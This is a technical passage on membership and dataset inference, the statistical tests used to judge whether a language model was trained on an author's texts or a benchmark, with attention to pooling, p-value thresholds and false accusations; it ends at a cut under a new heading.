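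Without a reference model, the plain loss had an AUC of 0.519 and the zlib score 0.517, whereas the zlib score had averaged 0.68 in OLMo-Detect. The figures are not directly comparable because the experiments differ in several ways, including how often the model saw the members. However, OLMo-Detect matched its groups on quality, date and vocabulary but not on difficulty, so some of the success it reported may have come from members that were easier to predict even without training on them.

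Tests that use the twin can reach an AUC above 0.767. Combining the gain with Min-K% Prob raised the AUC to 0.816 and the TPR at 1% FPR to 5.0%. The researchers did not try tests that use the model's internal weights or query it further.

### Repeated, forgotten and retrained

The figures so far are for documents that appeared once. Banaei and colleagues also inserted some arXiv papers between two and 32 times, and the effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies. The share of members identified at 1% FPR rose from 6% for one copy to 14% for two, 41% for four and 79% for eight. These percentages are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level, so one or two non-members set the threshold. Even so, a text that appears eight times in the training data is clearly easier to identify than one that appears once. A popular book or a widely syndicated article could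 easily appear that often if the developer did not remove duplicates, but an obscure essay probably would not.

Later training weakens the trace. The researchers scored every document on copies of the model saved every 1,000 updates. A document's gain over its partner stayed at zero until the model trained on the document, then jumped, then declined as the model trained on other text. For documents used in the first 4,000 of the stage's 23,852 updates, about 21% of the peak gain remained at the end. For those used after update 20,000, about 82% remained.

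Yet early and late documents were about equally detectable at the end of the stage. Because the learning rate fell during training, early documents caused larger adjustments to the model and left a trace about four times as strong, but most of that trace had faded by the end. Someone who examined only the finished model would have concluded that nothing had been forgotten. Hayes and colleagues, who used other training schedules, usually found documents from late in training easier to detect.

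The results are limited because the experiment used only one model, with a billion parameters, and covered only the last 50 billion tokens of its training. Repeating the 4 trillion tokens before them would have cost too much. Much of a developer's text enters training during that longer first stage, so far more training follows it. Its trace may be much fainter, or the higher learning rate in that stage may partly make up for the delay. Nobody has run the corresponding experiment on the first stage. The inserted documents also began exactly where one of the model's text windows began, which probably made them a little easier to detect than documents packed in the usual way.

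Developers train a model further before releasing it as an assistant. To test whether the evidence survives this, Banaei and colleagues put both the altered model and the twin through the institute's full recipe. They trained them first on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally with rewards for correct mathematics and for following instructions. Afterwards, 89% of the average effect remained. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697, while the TPR at 1% FPR changed little, from 3.8% to 4.7%.

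The additional training changed which documents provided the evidence. The correlation between a pair's effect before and after it was only 0.32, so many members that had stood out in the original model no longer did. The AUC for StackExchange posts fell from 0.962 to 0.745, almost level with full arXiv papers, which went from 0.718 to 0.737. The high detection rates for short posts therefore may not carry over to a finished assistant. The 89% that remained was measured against a twin that had gone through identical further training, so an outsider testing a commercial assistant would need a reference model that matches those later stages as well.

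## How dataset inference pools weak signals over many documents

A passage's membership score depends mostly on how predictable the passage is, and predictability varies so much between passages that it hides the slight change training makes to the score. Averaging the scores of many passages reduces this variation without reducing the change from training. Similarly, an opinion poll needs answers from several thousand voters to detect a two-point lead.

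### How an average sharpens the signal

Suppose that a higher score indicates membership, and that members score $d$ standard deviations higher than non-members on average. If the scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, the AUC for a single document is

$$\text{AUC}_1=\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The $\sqrt{2}$ comes from comparing two random documents, since the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times that of one score. An AUC of 0.55 therefore means a gap of about 0.18 standard deviations between the mean scores.

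The mean of $n$ independent scores varies only $1/\sqrt{n}$ times as much as one score. When a tester compares the mean of $n$ members with the mean of $n$ non-members, the AUC becomes

$$\text{AUC}_n=\Phi\left(d\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}\right)$$

The expression inside the brackets is also the z-score she should expect, which is the difference between the two means divided by its standard error. For a single-document AUC of 0.55, the formula gives:

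| Documents in each group | AUC for the group means | Expected z | p-value at that z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 1.26 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | above 0.999 | 3.97 | 0.00004 |

Despite an AUC of 0.90, a tester with 100 documents on each side would typically get a p-value of only about 0.10. With 1,000 on each side, z is about 4, which chance alone would rarely produce.

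The number of documents needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. If the single-document AUC is 0.52 instead of 0.55, reaching a z of 4 takes about 6,400 documents in each group instead of 1,000. If the developer trained on only half of the suspect set, the average gap is halved, so the author needs four times as many documents.

### Where the formula is too optimistic

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Passages from one novel share characters, vocabulary and style, so if one passage is unusually easy for the model to predict, the others probably are too. If every pair of scores in the same group has a correlation of just 0.01, the expected z for 1,000 documents falls from 4.0 to 1.2, and adding more documents cannot raise it above 1.26. A thousand passages from one book are therefore much weaker evidence than one passage from each of a thousand books.

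Normality matters less, because averages of many scores tend towards a normal distribution even when the individual scores do not. Extreme scores can still make pooling less effective than the single-document AUC suggests, because they widen the spread of an average, whereas an AUC depends only on the order of the scores. In the OLMo 2 twin experiment, Banaei and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.990 for groups of 20 documents, but the formula predicts about 0.999 from their single-document AUC of 0.767. The members' average advantage was 0.77 times the non-members' standard deviation, rather than the 1.03 that an AUC of 0.767 implies under normality. With 0.77, the formula predicts 0.993 for 20 documents, much closer to the measured value.

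Like the matched pairs in that experiment, the two groups must also differ only in whether the model was trained on them, because the effect of any other difference on the test statistic also grows with $\sqrt{n}$.

### A test in four stages

Maini and colleagues turned this arithmetic into a procedure for an arbiter. In the first stage, the author gives the arbiter the suspect set, such as the published chapters of her book, and a held-out set, such as rejected drafts of those chapters. The arbiter randomly splits each set into part A, used to design the test, and part B, used to run it.

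Next, the arbiter computes 52 membership scores for every passage in part A. They include the loss, the zlib ratio, Min-K% Prob, and scores that measure how the model reacts to typing errors, deleted words, changed capitals or synonyms. Others compare the model with one of four reference models, none of which had trained on general web text. Many of the scores are nearly duplicates, for example where one uses a ratio and another uses a difference.

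Dataset inference combines many scores because no single one worked everywhere. A score based on replacing words with synonyms separated members from non-members well among philosophy papers in the Pile, but did worse than guessing on medical abstracts. Even within one source, the AUC of Min-K% Prob ranged from 0.4 to 0.7 depending on the sample of documents.

In the third stage, the arbiter fits a linear regression to part A, labelling every suspect passage 0 and every held-out passage 1. The regression weights each score by how well it helps distinguish the two sets, so the author doesn't need any confirmed members to set up the test. However, the regression will use any difference between the sets, whether or not training caused it.

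The last stage applies those weights, now fixed, to part B. With 52 scores to choose from, a regression can nearly always find some weighting that separates two sets of passages, even two random halves of the same set. A weighting that only fits accidents in part A should fail on fresh passages. The arbiter therefore computes the combined score for each passage in part B and compares the means with a t-test. For $n$ passages in each group, the usual statistic is

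$$t=\frac{\bar{m}_{\text{held-out}}-\bar{m}_{\text{suspect}}}{\sqrt{\left(s^2_{\text{held-out}}+s^2_{\text{suspect}}\right)/n}}$$

where $\bar{m}$ is a group's mean and $s$ its standard deviation. A large positive $t$ counts against the developer, because the suspect passages are closer to 0.

Before the t-test, Maini and colleagues also discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the combined scores. This stops a few odd passages from deciding the result, but it narrows the spread of the remaining scores, so an ordinary t-test gives p-values that are slightly too small.

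### Ten splits and one p-value

A single random division into A and B might be a lucky one, so the researchers repeated the procedure with ten different random seeds. The ten tests reuse the same passages and are therefore not independent. They combined the ten p-values as follows:

$$p_{\text{combined}}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{10}(1-p_i)$$

The combined value can never be smaller than the largest of the ten. Each factor $1-p_i$ lies between 0 and 1, and the smallest factor is $1-p_{\max}$. Multiplying it by the other nine cannot make it bigger, so the product is at most $1-p_{\max}$, and

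$$p_{\text{combined}}\ge 1-(1-p_{\max})=p_{\max}$$

Repeating the test on more splits therefore cannot make an insignificant result significant. Ten p-values of 0.01 combine to 0.096. If nine splits give 0.001 and the tenth gives 0.2, the combined p-value is 0.21, which is too high to show that the developer trained on the text.

The rule makes the researchers' threshold of 0.1 stricter than it looks. The combined value falls below 0.1 only if the ten p-values average less than about 0.0105. Statisticians have proved that twice the average of several p-values is also a valid p-value, no matter how strongly the tests depend on one another. So if each of the ten is valid, the procedure produces a false accusation at most about 2% of the time.

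### Results on the Pile

Maini and colleagues tested the procedure on 20 parts of the Pile, using Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters. They took the suspect sets from the Pile's training portion and the held-out sets from its validation portion. With the largest model and 1,000 examples from each set, the combined p-value was below 0.1 for all 20 parts, and many of the values were around $10^{-30}$ or lower.

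Detection needed only about 100 examples for more than half of the parts, and up to 1,000 for the hardest. It was easier on larger models, and easier still when EleutherAI had left duplicates in the training data. The regression's weights varied with the kind of text. For one collection of web pages it relied on altered copies of the text, while for another it made no use of them and relied on perplexity.

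By the pooling formula, a p-value of $10^{-30}$ with 1,000 passages on each side corresponds to a single-passage AUC of about 0.64. When Duan and colleagues ran their five scores on Pythia models trained on deduplicated data, none reached an AUC of 0.6 on any data except GitHub. Combining 52 scores, including several that use reference models, could explain the higher AUC. A slight mismatch between the Pile's training and validation portions could also contribute, and Wang and colleagues later showed that deduplication can create such a mismatch.

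To look for false positives, Maini and colleagues split each validation set, which the model had not trained on, into two subsets of 500 examples and treated one as the suspect set. None of the 20 comparisons gave a p-value below 0.1. The paper reports these p-values inconsistently, as all above 0.5 in its introduction and above 0.1 in the caption to its main chart. The discrepancy matters little, because the rule for combining p-values pushes the result towards 1 when the model did not train on the suspect set. For example, ten p-values of 0.07 would combine to more than 0.5.

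Twenty trials without a false positive do not by themselves establish a low error rate. A test that wrongly accused one developer in ten would still produce no false positives in 20 independent trials about 12% of the time. The researchers also tried several ways of handling outliers and rejected some that produced false positives, so they chose the final procedure partly because it passed this check. The check compared random halves of one validation set, which cannot differ systematically. It therefore shows that the procedure avoids false positives when the held-out set is ideal, but an author's drafts may not be an ideal held-out set.

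Maini and colleagues state three conditions for using the test:

- The suspect set and the held-out set must be independent draws from the same distribution, so that they differ only by chance apart from any training.
- The held-out set must have stayed strictly private, so that the developer cannot have trained on it.
- The tester must be able to obtain the model's loss on each passage.

The first is a claim about how two sets of texts would have scored under a model that nobody has trained, and the t-test cannot check it. The second concerns the author's files, and she may be able to document it. An arbiter with legal powers could secure the third.

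### From sentences to collections

*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the procedure to measure how often the test would be right about different collections of the same kind, which a p-value for each part of the Pile does not show. The paper used ten scores instead of 52 and computed AUCs for four sizes of text: sentences averaging 43 tokens, paragraphs of up to 2,048 tokens, whole documents, and collections of documents.

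For whole documents and collections, they split the text into paragraphs, gave each paragraph one combined score, and compared the scores with those of known non-members. They fitted the weights on 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members. These labeled examples gave them a considerable advantage over the procedure of Maini and colleagues, but an author who still needs to prove that a model was trained on her work would not have 1,000 confirmed members.

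The table gives AUCs for two kinds of text. The pre-training columns are for Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters. The other two columns are for the 2.8-billion-parameter model after four more passes of training on documents from the Pile's validation portion.

| Size of text | arXiv, pre-training | Wikipedia, pre-training | arXiv, further training | Wikipedia, further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
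| Sentence | 0.501 | 0.507 | 0.498 | 0.498 |
| Paragraph | 0.528 | 0.523 | 0.587 | 0.577 |
| Document | 0.697 | 0.560 | 0.582 | 0.590 |
| Collection of 500 documents | 0.943 | 0.844 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

Puerto and colleagues could nearly always tell whether a collection of 500 papers had been in the original training data, even though the AUC for a single paragraph was only 0.528. Sentences carried no usable signal. They found that aggregation began to work once the paragraph AUC exceeded about 0.51. At a paragraph AUC of 0.51, collection AUCs ranged from 0.5 to 0.65, and at 0.53, they ranged from 0.6 to 0.9.

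These results agree fairly well with the pooling formula if each document contributes one independent paragraph. For 500 documents, the formula predicts 0.94 for arXiv and 0.90 for Wikipedia. But the average arXiv paper has about seven paragraphs of 2,048 tokens, and if those were independent too, the prediction would be almost exactly 1. The agreement also depends on which paragraph AUCs are used. An appendix to the paper gives higher ones for the same model, 0.557 for arXiv and 0.553 for Wikipedia, and with these the formula predicts more than 0.99 for both collections, well above what Puerto and colleagues measured.

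Detection was much worse on other sources, even in collections of 500. The AUC was 0.55 for web pages and for court opinions, 0.62 for a second set of web pages, and 0.50 for GitHub. Maini and colleagues had detected training on every part of the Pile they tried, but they used a larger model and many more scores, including some based on reference models, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Together they show how much the result depends on the choice of scores. Puerto and colleagues left out every source with fewer than 3,000 validation and test documents, including all the collections of books, so their figures do not directly measure detection on novels.

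For collections of arXiv papers, the AUC also rose with model size, from 0.718 at 2.8 billion parameters to 0.943 at 6.9 billion.

There were too few non-members to form many separate collections, so the researchers drew 1,000 overlapping collections from the members and 1,000 from the non-members. The Pile, for example, has about 4,800 arXiv papers outside the training portion, enough for at most nine separate collections of 500. Any chance difference between the two pools of documents carries over into all the overlapping collections, so even a small difference can make the test look reliable. This may be why results for Hacker News discussions varied so much between random seeds, with an average AUC of 0.709 and a standard deviation of 0.340.

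Puerto and colleagues also report that a larger set of known non-members did not improve the AUC, and conclude that authors do not need a large held-out set. That conclusion holds for ranking collections against one another, because an error in the non-members' average shifts every collection's score by roughly the same amount and leaves the order unchanged. But a dispute involves only one collection, and an error in the average would distort the comparison between that collection and the non-members, so the author still needs a held-out set large enough to measure the average well.

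### Further training and fine-tuning

Further training on a small dataset is easier to detect than pre-training. On the same 2.8-billion-parameter model, dataset inference reached an AUC of 0.665 for collections of 500 Wikipedia articles from the original training data and 0.997 for articles from the additional training. Puerto and colleagues needed only 100 of the additional articles to exceed 0.9. The model had trained on these articles last and had gone through them four times.

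Pooling within a single document helped much less. After further training on arXiv papers, the AUC was 0.587 for a paragraph and 0.582 for a whole paper, so the extra paragraphs added nothing, although they had added a good deal in the pre-trained model. Paragraphs from the same paper may be too alike to count as separate evidence, but that would not explain why the two models differ.

Training data was easiest to detect when a model had been fine-tuned on a specific task. Puerto and colleagues tested Phi-2, a small model that they had earlier fine-tuned to answer questions with written-out reasoning. The test had an AUC of 0.793 on single questions and 0.993 on sets of 20. When they replaced a fifth of the questions in a set with ones the model had not trained on, the test still classified the set as training data. They say the results could be strong evidence in lawsuits over fine-tuning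 data. For an author whose book was used in pre-training, the relevant figures are in the first two columns of the table.

### Detecting a collection without naming its members

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) argue in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* that earlier versions of dataset inference assume that documents are independent and offer no guarantee when they are related. They replace the t-test with a permutation test. The tester gives each document one score, measures how much the suspect and held-out scores differ, then randomly shuffles the labels "suspect" and "held-out" many times. The p-value is the share of arrangements, including the original, that produce a difference at least as large as the original one.

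This test requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that if the developer used none of the suspect documents, swapping any of them with held-out ones would not change the joint distribution of scores. The scores don't have to be normally distributed or fully independent. Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence, but it is no easier to satisfy when the held-out documents are drafts or later publications.

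Niu and colleagues tried the test on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with arXiv papers, after fitting their score on documents they knew to be inside or outside the training data. Half of the papers in each collection they tested came from the training data. At a 5% significance level, the test detected about 75% of collections of 30 papers and all collections of 100.

They then tried to identify which papers in the collection were members, allowing no more than 10% of the identified papers to be wrong on average. In the half-and-half collections, the procedure identified fewer than 10% of the members. Even when every paper in the collection was a member, it identified only 11% to 13% of them. This is a serious limitation where damages depend on which works a developer used, or how many.

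### What a threshold of 0.1 means for an accusation

A scientist may call a result with a p-value below 0.1 suggestive. If an arbiter accused developers by that standard, and the test flagged exactly 10% of innocent developers, a positive result would multiply the odds of guilt by at most ten. If developers had trained on one in ten of the collections the arbiter examined, nearly half of the accusations would be false, even if the test detected every collection that was used.

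Repeated testing increases the risk of a false accusation. If an author tests ten models, none of which was trained on her work, and the tests are independent, she has a 65% chance of at least one false accusation at a significance level of 0.1. At a level of 0.001, the chance is about 1%. Trying several selections of her passages, or several held-out sets, and reporting only the most incriminating result also increases this risk.

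The combining rule of Maini and colleagues keeps the rate of false accusations near or below 2% when its conditions hold, but someone who applied their threshold of 0.1 to only one split would lose that protection. No threshold is standard in later work. Niu and colleagues use 0.05, and *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) gives 0.01 for dataset inference. An arbiter would do better to fix a strict threshold before seeing any scores and to publish the p-value with the verdict, because p-values of 0.09 and $10^{-30}$ both pass at 0.1.

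Even a p-value of $10^{-30}$ accounts only for chance in how the passages were split between the two sets, and assumes the sets are otherwise alike. Niu and colleagues prove that a departure from exchangeability can raise the error rate by as much as the size of the departure, measured as the largest difference it makes to the probability of any outcome. If the departure is 0.05, a test designed to accuse 5% of innocent developers may accuse up to 10% of them. For an author with 1,000 passages, a mismatch between her drafts and her published chapters can therefore be a much larger source of error than chance.

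## When dataset inference accuses the wrong model

Pooling strengthens every consistent difference between the suspect set and the held-out set, whether or not training caused it. Suppose that training raises members' scores by $d$ standard deviations on average, and that an unrelated difference, such as a plainer style, raises the suspect set's scores by another $b$. With $n$ documents in each group, the tester should expect a z-score of

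$$z=(d+b)\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}$$

The test measures only the sum of $b$ and $d$, so it cannot separate them. If the developer did not train on the text, $d$ is zero and the whole result comes from $b$.

A bias of 0.1 standard deviations is small, equivalent to an AUC of only 0.53 on single documents. For an innocent developer it has these effects:

| Documents in each group | Expected z | One-sided p-value at that z | Chance of a false accusation at a threshold of 0.05 | The same at a threshold of 0.001 |
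|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 17% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 2.24 | 0.013 | 72% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 7.07 | below $10^{-12}$ | almost 100% | almost 100% |

If an author gets a borderline result and then tests ten times as much text, the evidence for a false accusation may go from doubtful to seemingly overwhelming.

In the procedure of Maini and colleagues, a bias that makes the suspect set look less familiar may not protect the developer from a false accusation, because the regression can give a score a negative weight if that helps to separate the two sets. The regression also combines the scores in the way that best separates the sets, so the combined score can have a larger bias than any single score.

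Testing many collections adds errors due to chance. At a threshold of 0.1, an arbiter who tests 20 collections that the developer never used will make two false accusations on average. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, to 0.005, cuts the average to 0.1 false accusations, but only if the sets match. With a bias of 0.1 standard deviations and 1,000 documents in each set, the arbiter will still make about seven false accusations in 20 tests at the stricter threshold.

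### One blogger's posts, split at random

In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025), Zhao, Maini and colleagues, two of whom had helped invent the original procedure, tested whether one author's writing is uniform enough to avoid this problem. They took 1,400 posts by a single blogger, all newer than the Pile, and shuffled them before dividing them up. Then they trained a small Pythia model for one further pass on 450 of the posts and split the rest, which the model had never seen, into a suspect set and a held-out set.

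Dataset inference wrongly indicated in every test that the model had been trained on the posts. The p-value was 0.002 with five passages per post, and below 0.001 with 10, 15, 20 or 25.

A blind baseline would have given little warning. Zhao and colleagues trained a small neural classifier on the text. It is more sensitive than a word classifier, but with five passages per post its AUC was 0.520, which most arbiters would accept as a good match. With 25 passages per post, the AUC was 0.586.

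They attribute the false positives to differences in subject from post to post. But a random division does not favour either set, so the fault is probably in the t-test, which wrongly treats passages from the same post as independent evidence. If passages from the same post ended up in both part A and part B, the regression could also have learned to recognise particular posts. The permutation test of Niu and colleagues uses one score per post, so it would not count a single post as 25 pieces of evidence. But it would not stop an author from deliberately supplying a mismatched held-out set to incriminate a developer.

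### Synthetic held-out text

Zhao and colleagues propose that the arbiter generate the held-out set instead of asking the author for one. Their first attempts failed. When GPT-4 paraphrased the suspect texts, the neural classifier distinguished originals from paraphrases with an AUC of 0.99, partly because GPT-4 overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover". The method they settled on has five steps:

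1. Cut the author's documents into passages of at most 64 tokens, shuffle the passages and divide them into two groups.
2. Train a generator on the first group, so that it learns to imitate the author. They used Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters.
3. Cut each passage in the second group in two, and have the generator write a new ending for the first part. The author's real endings become the suspect set and the synthetic endings become the held-out set.
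4. Train a text classifier to distinguish real endings from synthetic ones. Train a second, combined classifier that also receives the disputed model's membership scores.
5. Test on fresh endings whether the combined classifier separates the two kinds better than the text classifier does.

Each real ending and its synthetic partner continue the same words, so they can be compared directly. In one patent for storing athletic equipment, the real text went on to mention hockey sticks, while the generator wrote "multiple pairs of basketballs".

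The last two steps are meant to correct for any remaining gap between real and synthetic text. Write $c(x)$ for the probability a classifier gives that ending $x$ is synthetic. The null hypothesis is that membership scores add nothing to the separation:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[c_{\text{comb}}(x_{\text{syn}})-c_{\text{comb}}(x_{\text{real}})\right]\le\mathbb{E}\left[c_{\text{text}}(x_{\text{syn}})-c_{\text{text}}(x_{\text{real}})\right]$$

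If a t-test rejects the null hypothesis, the arbiter concludes that the developer trained on the author's text. As another safeguard, Zhao and colleagues force every regression weight to be positive. Generated text is usually simpler than human writing, so a model tends to have a lower loss on it even without training on the author's work. An unrestricted regression could use that difference by giving the loss a negative weight.

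The method gave the right answer in both tests on the blog posts. When the model had trained on the posts, the combined classifier had an AUC of 0.556, against 0.538 for text alone (p = 0.01). When it had not, the AUCs were 0.539 and 0.538 (p = 0.13). On 16 parts of the Pile, with a Pythia model of one billion parameters and a threshold of 0.05, the method detected all 16 training sets and flagged none of the 16 unseen sets. Without the correction, a comparison of real and synthetic text gave p-values below 0.001 whether or not the model had trained on the real text.

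The clean result depends on the threshold. Four of the 16 unseen sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, although the paper's text says they were all above 0.1. At the original procedure's threshold of 0.1, all four would be false accusations. A valid test would make 1.6 on average, though the excess could be chance. On two larger Pythia models, unseen court opinions had a p-value of 0.05, which is at the stricter threshold. The researchers also discarded a different share of outliers for each size of model, from 1% for the largest to 20% for the smallest. An arbiter would have to choose that share without knowing whether the model was trained on the text.

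The arbiter no longer has to assume that the author has a private, matching held-out set, but he does have to assume that the text classifier detects every difference between real and synthetic text that could affect the membership scores. That is a strong assumption for a two-layer classifier trained on 2,000 endings. The disputed model is a much more capable model of text, so its scores may help identify synthetic endings even if it never trained on the author's work. Forcing the weights to be positive addresses only the usual case, where the synthetic text is easier to predict.

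### Audits of benchmark-sized sets

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested both versions of dataset inference on sets of documents and test questions of the size that people dispute. Most of these sets contained no more than a few thousand items. The paper also tested CoDeC, which puts another example from the same set in front of each item and counts how often this makes the model less confident. A high count is supposed to indicate that the model trained on the set.

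They used 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The table gives the number of correct verdicts where the researchers knew the answer:

| Task | Original procedure | Synthetic held-out text | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four parts of the Pile, four Pythia models | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| Three benchmarks, three OLMo 2 models | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
| Two medical benchmarks, seven models | 18 of 28 | not run | 11 of 28 |
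| Three Polish datasets, eleven models | 47 of 66 | not run | 35 of 66 |
| Total | 105 of 144 | 25 of 47 | 71 of 144 |

Altogether, 201 of 335 verdicts were correct, or 60%. That overstates how well the methods work, because in most cases the model had not trained on the set. Always answering "not trained" would have been correct in 96 of 144 cases each for the original procedure and CoDeC, and in 28 of 47 for synthetic text. Only the original procedure did better than that.

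The method worked best on the Pile, where the held-out texts came from the collection's own test portion. It produced no false positives there and detected training on three of the four sources at every model size. It missed the fourth source, web pages, at every size, with p-values between 0.95 and 1.00. Zarzecki and colleagues nonetheless describe the method as correct across all model sizes in this task.

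The procedure failed when the held-out set was a benchmark's official test portion. OLMo 2's developers had trained it on the training questions of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. According to their documentation, they had not trained it on those of MMLU, a general-knowledge test, or DROP, a reading test. Dataset inference flagged the training questions of all three benchmarks in all three models. Going by the documentation, six of the nine accusations were wrong, and the three correct ones are weak evidence that the method works, because the result was positive every time. The likely cause is that a benchmark's training and test questions do not always come from the same source or have the same difficulty. Web pages in the training data could also have contained MMLU or DROP questions, in which case some of the six accusations would be correct.

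That excuse is less plausible for PLLuM, a family of Polish models. In the final stage of training, its developers trained only the chat versions, not the base or instruction versions, on a set of preference data. The procedure flagged this data in all eleven models, including the eight that had not trained on it. It also missed real training data, detecting only one of 12 training sets on the example answers used in an earlier stage and four of 14 on the medical benchmarks.

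Zarzecki and colleagues also applied the procedure to company models whose training data is secret. It flagged GSM8K's training questions in Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 but not in Google's Gemma 3. They infer that Google probably did not train Gemma 3 on those questions. But in the other tasks, the procedure missed 25 of the 48 sets that the models had trained on, so a negative result is weak evidence that a model was not trained on a set.

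### Why the synthetic version failed on small sets

On the Pile task, the synthetic method missed all 16 training sets. The generator had only 2,000 documents per source and imitated them badly. The text classifier distinguished real endings from synthetic ones with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90, so the membership scores added little. For web pages and the smallest Pythia model, adding the scores raised the AUC from 0.880 to 0.899, with a p-value of 0.58.

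The method also produced four false positives, one for each model size, on Hacker News discussions that no Pythia model had trained on. The text classifier's AUC was 0.899, and adding the membership scores raised it to about 0.93, with p-values between 0.006 and 0.049. Training could not explain the increase, so the membership scores were apparently helping to identify synthetic text, contrary to the method's central assumption.

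To check whether the small sets had caused the errors, Zarzecki and colleagues repeated the test with the synthetic text released by Zhao and colleagues, who had trained their generator on nearly all of each source. The text classifier's AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, the false accusations disappeared, and correct verdicts rose from 12 to 23 out of 32.

Even then, the method detected only seven of the 16 training sets, whereas Zhao and colleagues had reported success on all 16 combinations of source and model size. Zarzecki and colleagues used four membership scores and kept the settings fixed across models, which may explain the difference. If so, two competent experts could apply the same method to the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

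These results matter to authors as well as people who check benchmarks. A 100,000-word novel contains only about 2,000 passages of 64 tokens. Zhao and colleagues set aside that many for the comparison alone and trained the generator on the rest, so a single novel would leave nothing to train the generator on.

### Working from written answers alone

Both versions need the disputed model's token probabilities, which the developer may refuse to provide. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses the model's written answers instead and doesn't need a held-out set. It is for collections of questions with example answers, the kind developers use to turn a language model into an assistant.

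The simplest test, counting how often the disputed model repeats the collection's answers, is unreliable because many questions have an obvious answer. Zhou and colleagues tried it on 9,157 questions from a published collection. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had not trained on the collection, gave close copies of 620 of the answers. After they fine-tuned it on the collection, the number rose to 1,490. A count of several hundred therefore can't show that a model trained on the collection unless we know how many answers a model that had not trained on it would repeat.

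The arbiter gets that comparison from reference models. He takes five open models that were not trained on the collection and fine-tunes a copy of each on it. He keeps only the questions for which fine-tuning moved every model's answer markedly closer to the collection's. He then asks the disputed model those questions. A question counts against the developer if its answer is clearly closer in meaning to those of all five fine-tuned copies than to those of the five originals. If most questions count against the developer, the arbiter accuses him.

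On four collections, the method correctly classified all 80 cases in which a model had trained on the collection and all 80 in which a model had trained on unrelated data. To test the harder case of an innocent developer who used similar data, Zhou and colleagues split each collection in half, treated one half as the author's property and fine-tuned innocent models on the other. The method produced no false positives for two of the collections. Among innocent models taken from public sources, it wrongly flagged two of 20 for the third collection and three of 20 for the fourth. It flagged none of the 20 further innocent models that shared an architecture with the reference models.

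Only 20 models were judged, so three false accusations are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. The majority rule has no p-value that could narrow this range. Using 14 reference models from seven architectures reduced the false accusations to zero on the third collection and two on the fourth, but it often left fewer than 50 usable questions, so a few odd answers could reverse the verdict. The method also became less sensitive when a developer trained on only part of a collection. With half of the examples, it missed up to three of ten models.

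Zhou and colleagues need neither token probabilities nor a held-out set, but they assume that the reference models never saw the disputed text and that fine-tuning them on it imitates how the developer trained on it. Both assumptions are reasonable for a new collection of questions and answers. But for a well-known novel, an arbiter would struggle to find five capable models whose developers had certainly left it out, and fine-tuning is a poor imitation of one pass over the book partway through pre-training.

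*Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) tests a different text-only method on parts of the Pile. At a threshold of 0.1, the method made one false accusation against each of two small GPT-Neo models and none against the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX.

### Estimating how much a developer used

A court may want to know how much of a collection the developer used, because American fair-use law considers the amount taken from a work. Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026) propose a method for estimating that share in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*. They have tested the method only on image generators, so its accuracy on text is unknown.

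An earlier method required the tester to train imitations of the disputed model. For one of the generators in the study, training a single imitation would take more than 1,500 hours on a high-end processor, while the whole new method takes about 43 minutes. In the new method, the tester first uses a different kind of image generator to make a variation of each suspect picture, and these variations serve as known non-members. He then passes the original pictures through the same compression step that the generator uses, so that both groups have the same technical flaws, and computes membership scores for all of them.

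If $\pi$ is the share of suspect pictures that the developer used, the distribution of their scores should be a mixture of the members' and non-members' distributions:

$$p_{\text{suspect}}(s)=\pi\,p_{\text{member}}(s)+(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{non-member}}(s)$$

The tester finds the largest share of the suspect scores that the non-members' distribution could account for, and attributes the rest to members. For example, suppose 10% of the variations but only 6% of the suspect pictures score in a certain range. Non-members can then make up at most 60% of the suspect set, because a larger share would put more than 6% of the suspect pictures in that range. The estimate of $\pi$ is therefore at least 40%.

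With 1,000 pictures and four ways of fitting the mixture, the average error was 6 to 13 percentage points on four generators that build an image piece by piece. It was 22 to 28 points on the fifth, which starts from random noise and refines it. Always answering "55%" would have given an average error of 25 points over shares from 10% to 100%, so the method was of little or no use on the fifth generator.

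Łapacz and colleagues assume that their variations have the same scores as real pictures that the developer left out, and this assumption replaces the imitation models and the real held-out set. It is the original matching condition applied to synthetic data. If the variations' scores differ for any reason other than membership, the method can attribute the difference to members and overestimate the share of members.

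Their tests omit the case that matters most to an innocent developer, where the true share is zero, because existing dataset inference already answers the yes-or-no question for image generators. But that test needs a real held-out set, which an author usually does not have. An estimated share cannot fall below zero, so for an innocent developer every error is an overestimate. Without tests at zero, nobody knows how large an estimate must be before it is evidence of any use.

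## What a positive result shows when near-copies exist

A developer may leave out the text in dispute and still train on a close copy of it. A news story can run on an agency's website and, lightly edited, in dozens of newspapers. A novel can go through several editions, while reviewers quote it and fans repost chapters. In such cases, "the model was trained on this text" could mean that the developer used one particular file or got the same words from somewhere else, and a membership score may be high either way.

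### No agreed limit for a copy

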